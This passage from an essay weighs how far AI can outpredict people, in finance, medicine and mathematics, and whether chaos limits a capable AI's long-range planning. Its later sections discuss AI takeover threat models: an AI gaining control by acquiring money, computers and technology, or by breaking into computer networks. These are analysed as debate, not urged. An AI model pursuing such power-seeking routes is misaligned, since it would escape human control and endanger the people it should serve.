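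More independent evidence comes from Market Pulse, a finance tournament on Metaculus where Preseen's bot finished ahead of every human. But that is a single contest, and the live trading contests were too short to show skill. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the excitement goes well beyond what anyone has measured.

### More consistent forecasts

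The evidence for an advantage from consistency is much stronger. In the bail study, a model that predicted what judges would usually decide did better than the judges' actual decisions, and simple formulas have matched or beaten clinicians in most comparisons since the 1950s. The success of simple formulas also means that people don't need advanced AI to become more consistent. A hospital that already uses a good formula would gain little consistency from a language model.

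Language models also need extra steps to produce consistent forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that forecasts the same event several times. These forecasts often disagree, so a supervising AI agent reconciles them, and a statistical correction then adjusts for the models' usual biases.

Reconciling forecasts can work better than averaging them. Suppose two forecasters give 80% and a third gives 20% because it misread a deadline. The average is 60%, but a supervisor that spots the mistake can return 80%. Stadie and colleagues report that their system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system also searches high-quality news sources, so its overall score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reconciling forecasts.

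### New information

Making forecasts cheaper, more frequent or more consistent doesn't raise the ceiling on accuracy, but new information can. Preseen's system got such information by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few of its human rivals could have done. One question isn't enough to tell how much this kind of reading helps.

Medicine has better evidence, such as AI heart-scan measurements that predicted death slightly better than clinicians' measurements did. The Swedish breast-screening trial provides even stronger evidence because it was randomized, but it mainly tested whether AI could find cancers that already existed.

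Whoever has better information often predicts better, with or without AI. A single blood test predicted diabetes better than the AI model Delphi-2M did, and asking Dutch people whether they planned to have children predicted who would have them better than government records on millions of people did.

### Acting instead of predicting

A shopkeeper who can't tell whether it will rain on Saturday can hedge by stocking both umbrellas and sun cream, which makes the forecast matter less. Steering goes further than hedging because it changes the outcome itself.

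*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which has one rod hinged to the end of another and swings chaotically. A fast enough vibration makes it stand upright, so an engineer can know where it will be without being able to predict how it would have swung. The physics is well established, but a pendulum is a simple machine and nobody is trying to push it the other way. There is much less evidence that AI can steer markets or politics like this.

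### Why mathematics and programming are different

AI made its most striking gains of 2026 in fields with almost no irreducible error, including mathematics, where it proved the Riemann hypothesis. Daniel Reeves writes in AGI Friday that the newest models are overtaking the best people at much of mathematics and coding. A year earlier, he adds, people could still doubt whether AI saved programmers any time.

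Low noise makes the limit on accuracy high in these fields. AI has come so far towards that limit partly because answers can be checked quickly and reliably.

| | Quick, reliable check | No quick check |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance matters little** | Proving a theorem | Working out who wrote an unsigned medieval manuscript |
| **Chance matters a lot** | Betting on share prices an hour ahead | Predicting which borders will change within 25 years |

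The manuscript had a definite author, so a perfectly informed scholar would always name the right person. But an AI system that suggests a name can't check whether that name is correct.

When answers can be checked, an AI system can benefit from trying repeatedly. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including a correct proof, which the checker will find. But after 500 attempts to name the manuscript's author, the system has no sure way to choose among the names it has produced.

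Checking also stops mistakes from piling up. If each step of an argument has a 99% chance of being right, a 500-step argument has less than a 1% chance of having no errors. At one error per million lines, a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would contain about 17 errors, and any of them could invalidate it. A proof checker rejects a faulty line, so the system can rewrite it.

Developers can also train models on checked answers. If a proof fails the check, the model can learn from the error. A forecast of 70% is much harder to learn from, because the event may happen whether the right probability was 50% or 90%. A trading system gets thousands of results a day, which helps average out the luck, but it can learn a small edge at most.

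Barak and Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that verifying an answer is generally easier than finding it. Physicists took a very long time to discover quantum mechanics, yet undergraduates now learn it. People can therefore check an AI system's proof and use it without trusting the system. But someone who receives a forecast of 7% for 2040 can check only the sources and the reasoning, and can't verify the number itself.

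Programming is less clear-cut than mathematics. Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for. A program can also pass every test and still be useless to its customers, because deciding which program to write partly involves predicting what they will find useful.

### Whether unpredictability limits long-range strategy

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman dispute the idea that a very capable AI could take control from humanity by out-planning it. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields. But people will have AI tools too, so they think the contest that matters is between people with those tools and an AI system pursuing its own long-term goals.

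Barak and Edelman distinguish work that others can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design, from a strategy whose value becomes clear only after years. Forecasting errors grow with the time horizon until the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb, and extra intelligence then brings little benefit. They conclude that an AI engineer may be far better than a human one, but an AI chief executive may have little advantage over a human one with AI advisers.

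They add that long-range strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. If every step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, 35% of ten-step plans reach the end, but only 0.5% of 50-step plans do. The system therefore learns little from most attempts at a long plan. AlphaZero, an AI program that mastered chess and Go, could return to any position and try another move, but a company can't replay the last ten years to test a different strategy.

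Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is weaker. In the Swedish army's intelligence tests, men who later became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for future heads of large companies and 0.6 for future mayors. Barak and Edelman argue that if this kind of intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

But selecting for any other trait, such as charisma, also lowers the average intelligence of those selected. Suppose the heads of large companies are the top one in 1,000 men on some overall measure of suitability, which puts them about 3.4 standard deviations above average. Their intelligence averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the correlation between intelligence and suitability would be 0.85 / 3.4, or 0.25. Intelligence would then be a modest advantage among many others. The data also can't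 show what would happen at levels of intelligence far above the human range.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) similarly argue from physics that even unlimited intelligence can't predict most of a chaotic system's future in detail. In pinball, for example, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper, so predicting its position to within 6 centimetres soon requires impossible precision.

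| Collisions ahead | Starting precision needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 mm |
| 8 | 0.00016 mm |
| 12 | 0.00000026 mm, about the width of an atom |

Heninger and Johnson add that the human brain may be partly chaotic, which would make people harder to manipulate. But salespeople and con artists manipulate people without predicting their every thought.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses this reasoning to dismiss stories in which an AI takes power by subtly changing someone's tone of voice to set off a long chain of events, since no intelligence could predict every link. But it also considers Barak and Edelman's conclusion unlikely, because people do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. It concludes that the argument shows the gap between AI and people with AI tools may be smaller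 than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

### How a planner can cope with uncertainty

Critics of the chaos argument often say that it would rule out human planning too. If unpredictability made long-term plans useless, people couldn't build railways or run space programmes. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that AI's advantage depends on how much predictable structure people have failed to find, and that there is no reason to assume little is left.

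Small advantages can also compound. If two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 12% because it makes slightly better decisions, the second will be 43% larger after 20 years. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that a better forecaster would also be better at noticing important questions and designing policies, and that these skills would reinforce each other. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure it. Compounding can also stop, as it did in the Kalshi founder's account when the system ran out of easy bets.

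A planner can also correct errors along the way. If a pinball player could measure the ball to within 0.1 mm after every two collisions and nudge it back on track, the error would reach only 2.5 mm before each correction, however long the game lasted. A real player can act only when the ball reaches the flippers, but can aim for the calmer parts of the table. According to a comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, chaotic systems are very sensitive at some points and insensitive at others, so a controller can concentrate on avoiding the sensitive ones.

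AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but only by adjusting what they do every day. Opponents can counteract these adjustments, so this kind of control is most powerful when no one opposes it. In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that someone who reacts faster can cancel a cleverer opponent's influence. A thermostat, for example, cancels the effect of an open window without any intelligence.

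Another commenter in that discussion suggests that a capable AI would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events, such as acquiring money, computers and better technology, which are useful in almost any future. In the comments on *AI will change the world but won’t take it over*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that chaos theory is the wrong tool because it describes systems that keep moving within fixed bounds, whereas wealth and technology have grown for centuries and show no sign of levelling off.

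One of the essay's authors replied that simple rules can predict such trends about as well as anything can, and that the rest is noise. This may be true, but it answers only part of the objection, because an AI system that is better at engineering could gain resources faster than its rivals even if everyone forecasts the trend equally well.

Another comment describes an AI system that avoids long plans and uses its engineering skill to break into computer networks. The author who replied to Kosoy described hacking as a fairly well-specified task with verifiable results. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at this kind of short-term work, so defenders would have strong AI tools too. Barak and Edelman suggest that these tools could greatly increase the number of systems with mathematically verified security.

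The limits on forecasting therefore rule out elaborate schemes that need every prediction to come true, but a very capable AI might still gain control by simpler means. Whether it could depends more on engineering and security than on forecasting, and those are fields where answers can be checked and AI is improving fastest. It also depends on whether the defenders' AI tools are as good as the attacker's and do what their users want.

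### Whether forecasting is typical of human skills

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception. They think AI can far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, and that people are already near the limit at many others, as they are at forecasting. Their main example of such a task, besides forecasting, is persuading people to act against their own interests.

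Reeves agrees with them about forecasting but thinks it is the exception. In AGI Friday, he predicts that AI will eventually be wildly better than people at most things, and he sees chess, mathematics and programming as early signs. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, because AI's failure to dominate either one wouldn't show that AI will be harmless.

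The comparison is exaggerated, since forecasters clearly differ in skill, but the reasoning holds. Chaos, competition and events that haven't happened yet limit how accurate forecasts can be, but they don't prevent anyone from proving a theorem. If AI levels off slightly above the best forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about forecasting, but we will have learned little about AI's limits in scientific research or engineering.

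Alexander gives such a plateau more weight. He thinks it might mean that the human level is special, in which case AI might level off at persuasion and research too. That would follow only if those skills had the same kind of limit. It would be more informative if AI far outperformed teams of top forecasters, because that would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor, who chose forecasting as a field where people have little room to improve.

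The evidence on whether people are close to their limits is mixed. Superforecasters may be fairly close on some questions, but hospice doctors and New York judges were not. Simple formulas can correct many of the errors that doctors and judges make. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about people who can use such tools, so evidence that unaided individuals fall short doesn't refute it.

The mathematical results of 2026 show that people were far from the limit in at least one field, even though brilliant mathematicians had worked on it for centuries. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics, like chess, is an exception. To decide which skills are exceptions, researchers would need a fair sample of the things people do. Researchers study the limits of prediction in weather, markets and elections because these are hard to predict, so they are not a fair sample. Many jobs also combine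 tasks where people are far from the limit with tasks where they are close to it. An engineer, for example, can test a new engine right away but has to guess whether anyone will want it in ten years.

Persuasion may be a better test than forecasting, and Reeves tentatively accepts it as a test. He reports that the latest AI models told him AI was already superhuman at persuasion but did not convince him. To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign people to talk to an AI system or a skilled human and count how many change their minds. This would be faster than ranking election forecasters.
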